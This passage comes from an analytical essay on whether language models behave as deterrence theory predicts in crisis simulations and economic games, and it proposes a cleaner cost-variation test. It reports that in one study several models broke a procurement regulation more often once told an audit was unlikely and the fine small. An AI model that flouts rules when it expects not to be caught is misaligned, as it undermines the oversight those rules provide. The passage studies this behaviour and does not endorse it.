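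Payne's simulated accidents could provide part of the answer, because they moved actions up the escalation ladder at random. Researchers could compare responses to raised and unraised actions when the player had chosen the same step and faced the same accident risk. With only 46 accidents, the estimate would be rough. It would also measure the effect of going further up the nuclear part of the ladder, not of crossing into it.

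Even with a good baseline, the 25% rate would mostly measure compellence rather than deterrence. Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps a rival from starting something, from compellence, which makes it stop or reverse what it has already started. He considered compellence harder, because the rival has to give way visibly. Payne writes that the models seemed to use nuclear weapons for compellence.

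### Challenges that never happen

Deterrence is most successful when no crisis occurs. Suppose 100 states want to challenge a rival, but 80 hold back because they expect resistance. The remaining 20 start a crisis, and five of them retreat when the defender threatens war. A researcher who studied only the crises would find that threats worked 25% of the time, even though deterrence restrained 85 of the 100 states.

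Achen and Snidal raised this objection to case studies of historical crises. It applies equally to simulations in which the prompt starts the crisis, because the models never had the chance to be deterred at the outset. Payne points out that the historical record may mislead in the opposite direction, because every crisis between nuclear powers so far has ended without nuclear use, which may make the norm against using the weapons look stronger than it is.

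The starting point can greatly affect whether people back down. In the University of Nottingham's *The long road to nowhere*, researchers paid volunteers to play either a single round of chicken or a four-stage escalation game with the same final payoffs. In the single round, 37% chose to carry on instead of backing down, compared with 79% in the last stage of the longer game.

The stand-off may have made people more aggressive, but selection could produce the same figures. Suppose 37 of every 100 people always carry on, and ten of the other 63 reach the final stage before backing down. Those 37 would then make up 79% of the 47 who got there, even if the stand-off had made nobody more aggressive. A simulation that begins at the equivalent of the final stage can't measure how many players would have turned back earlier.

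### Exact equilibrium and the direction of change

A model can play far from equilibrium and still behave as deterrence requires, because deterrence in practice depends on whether a challenger becomes less likely to challenge when its payoff from war falls.

In a mixed equilibrium, making war worse for the challenger may not make it back down more often. In the earlier bluffing example, if war were worth −20 to the challenger instead of −10, it would still press after a threat just as often, but weak defenders would bluff 58% of the time instead of 31%. The challenger would stop pressing after a threat only if its critical risk fell below 10%, the share of resolute defenders.

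Foster found that models don't follow this logic. As the row player's prize for one move rose, the equilibrium probability of that move stayed at one half. But when the prize was eight times the base amount, all six models chose that move in at least 95% of the replies in which they reasoned first. People chose it 96% of the time in an earlier experiment. The models failed the equilibrium test because they responded strongly to their own payoffs, but deterrence relies on that response.

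The models responded less well to the other player's payoffs. When the row player's prize rose from two to four times the base amount, most of the models playing the column role became less likely to choose the move that would give row that prize. But four of the six barely changed when the prize doubled again, though the equilibrium probability falls from 25% to 12.5%. Nemotron hardly reacted because it almost always chose whichever option came first. Whether a threat is credible depends on the defender's payoffs, so models may be better at recognising what they would lose in a war than at working out whether the other side would fight. Foster's game varied prizes instead of penalties, so this is only indirect evidence.

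### A better test

A more direct test would change only the challenger's payoff for war. With payoffs of 5 for winning and 1 for holding back, reducing the payoff for war from −10 to −40 lowers the critical risk from 4/15 (27%) to 4/45 (9%). The table shows the average payoff from challenging at three levels of risk, which can be compared with the constant payoff of 1 for holding back.

| Chance of war | War pays −10 | War pays −40 | Prediction |
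|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.25 | 2.75 | Challenge in both |
| 15% | 2.75 | −1.75 | Stop challenging |
| 30% | 0.5 | −8.5 | Hold back in both |

The defender should be a program that resists with a stated probability. Otherwise, a challenger might change its behaviour because it expects the defender to change too. Researchers would need to tell the model to maximise its average payoff, use neutral labels, and ask it separately which choice has the higher average payoff. The game should start before any challenge, so that the model can choose not to make one.

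The rows with a 5% and a 30% chance of war help rule out other explanations. A model that avoided large negative numbers might stop challenging at 5% as well. A model that swerved out of habit would not challenge in any of the six cases. To test credibility, researchers could keep the payoff for war at −10 and raise the chance of resistance from 15% to 30%, which should also stop the challenge.

### The closest experiments

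No published experiment seems to vary only a model challenger's losses from war. The closest evidence on credibility is Cobben and colleagues' test of promises and contracts, in which models challenged more when resistance seemed less likely, as the theory predicts.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the probability of a disaster in a game played by six copies of a model. Each copy started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool missed its target of 120, all the players lost their remaining units with a probability that ranged from 0 to 100%. Contributing an equal share of the target leaves each player with 20 units. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 36 units on average when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing when the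 risk is below one half and by meeting the target when it is higher.

Four of the five models contributed about an equal share at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, when a contribution could only lose them units. In an earlier experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90% and none did when it was 10%.

A very cautious player might reasonably pay to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain paying when there is no risk. The researchers then told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped paying at zero risk, though they still paid a full share at 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the size of the risk, paying 7.7 units at 10% and 20.1 at 90%.

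When Huynh and colleagues asked which strategy earned more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed. But the models' contributions in the same games hardly changed. This counts against the premise that players respond to expected cost, at least for these models when they aren't given a goal. The danger didn't come from an opponent, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models believe threats.

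In another experiment, stating a penalty made some models follow a rule less often. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models choose a supplier for a company. A regulation required a certified supplier, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one cost $2,800. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven of the models complied less often. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B's fell from 100% to 48%.

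Deterrence theory can explain this drop. Breaking the rule saved $2,400, and the fine was the same amount, so a certain fine would only have cancelled the saving. Because the fine was unlikely, breaking the rule was profitable on average. Before the prompt mentioned the fine, the models might have assumed a heavier penalty or simply obeyed the rule. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A state would make the equivalent mistake if it specified a punishment so mild that it reassured the challenger.

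The experiment also included a likely fine of $7,200, which should have restored compliance. Gemini complied only 18% of the time in one such condition, but the prompt there also said that the rule wasn't mandatory. Comparing this result with the one for the small fine therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the fine's size.

### Three readings of the results

Payne finds support for several strategic theories in his crises but argues that the crises also challenge deterrence theory. For example, opponents exploited GPT-5.2 even though they rated its resolve as highly credible more often than any other model's. But GPT-5.2 was credible because it consistently signalled restraint and then showed it. Deterrence theory predicts a challenge in that case, because a challenger who is confident that the defender won't fight faces a risk of war well below its critical risk. Payne also reports that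 the few threats that worked came from players who had already shown they would follow through, which fits the theory's premise about credibility.

Others read the results as rational play given the models' objectives. The clearest example is League and Dawson's border crisis, where nuclear use appeared after Red was ordered to prevail. Chupilkin's treatments also changed the frequency of war in the directions he expected from theory. This held within each model, even though some went to war much more often than others. This reading is convincing only when researchers fix the objective in advance. If they infer a new objective every time a model behaves unexpectedly, no result can count against the theory.

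A third possibility is that models reproduce what people have written about strategy. Payne considers this a likely source of their abilities, but it would weaken some of his evidence for the theories he tests. For instance, models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity in every power transition game, and he counts this as support for theories about rising powers. But the scenario had told the rising power that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that line in its reasoning.

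The cost-variation test could help distinguish between these readings. A model that follows the theory should change its choice when the cost of war crosses the threshold, even in an unfamiliar story, while one that only imitates strategic writing might discuss credibility fluently but ignore the change. Huynh and colleagues' models similarly gave the right answers without acting on them. Neither result would establish how governments behave. Chupilkin warns against generalising from models to states, and suggests using models to test whether a theory's mechanisms work as expected in a controlled setting.

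### People also miss equilibrium

People, like models, sometimes fail to play an equilibrium. Zheng and colleagues compared the two in a version of rock-paper-scissors with altered payoffs, where an equilibrium player chooses paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. For 36 of 90 people and 63 of 126 model runs, the next move depended detectably on the result of the previous round, a pattern an opponent could exploit.

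Models and people made different mistakes, however. Against one predictable program, models finished 4.5 wins ahead on average and people 2 ahead. Against another, people finished 6.4 wins ahead and models 6.4 behind. Human errors make exact equilibrium an unreasonable standard, but they don't show that models can stand in for people.

Quantal response equilibrium is a fairer benchmark because it allows for errors and makes costly ones rarer. *Learning Game Representations from Data Using Rationality Constraints* (2012) describes the usual version. Each player works out the expected payoff of every move, given how often the others choose theirs, and is more likely to choose moves with higher payoffs. With two moves, the probability of challenging is:

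P(challenge) = 1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

Here d is the payoff from challenging minus the payoff from holding back, and λ measures how sensitive the player is to that difference. If λ is 0, the player chooses at random. As λ grows, the player's choices approach a best response, and play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) reports that experiments with people give λ between 4 and 16 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. In a game with payoffs from −10 to 5, that corresponds to about 0.3 to 1.1 per point. The table applies two values in this range to the proposed test.

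| Chance of war | λ = 0.3, war pays −10 | λ = 0.3, war pays −40 | λ = 1, war pays −10 | λ = 1, war pays −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73% | 63% | 96% | 85% |
| 15% | 63% | 30% | 85% | 6% |
| 30% | 46% | 5% | 38% | Under 1% |

A player who makes such errors never completely stops challenging, but challenges less at every level of risk when the payoff from war is worse. Researchers could therefore find support for deterrence even if players don't suddenly stop challenging at the critical risk.

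Quantal response also helps to explain why people and models tried for the larger prize in Foster's game. When the prize is eight times the base amount, trying for it has the higher expected payoff if the other player makes it available more than one time in eight. Errors push that player's choices towards an even split, so the player will usually make it available more often than that.

The benchmark also has problems when researchers apply it to models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* points out that the estimate of λ depends on the size of the payoffs and on the sampling temperature. If λ stayed fixed, multiplying every payoff by ten should make mistakes much rarer, but doing this to Foster's prizes changed no model's average choice by more than 4.4 percentage points. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found broadly similar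 play at ordinary and high payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Models' errors may not be random, either. In the two versions of Foster's game with larger prizes, Gemma 4 saw 72 prompts as row player, and for 65 of them it made the same choice in all 40 replies. It departed from equilibrium because of how it responded to the payoffs and the wording.

This kind of error also cannot explain why so many models almost always swerve in chicken. Errors pull the rate of going straight towards 50%, so when a crash has a payoff of −10, errors with λ equal to 1 would raise that rate from the mixed equilibrium's 15% to 24%. Six of Cobben and colleagues' models instead went straight less often than in equilibrium.
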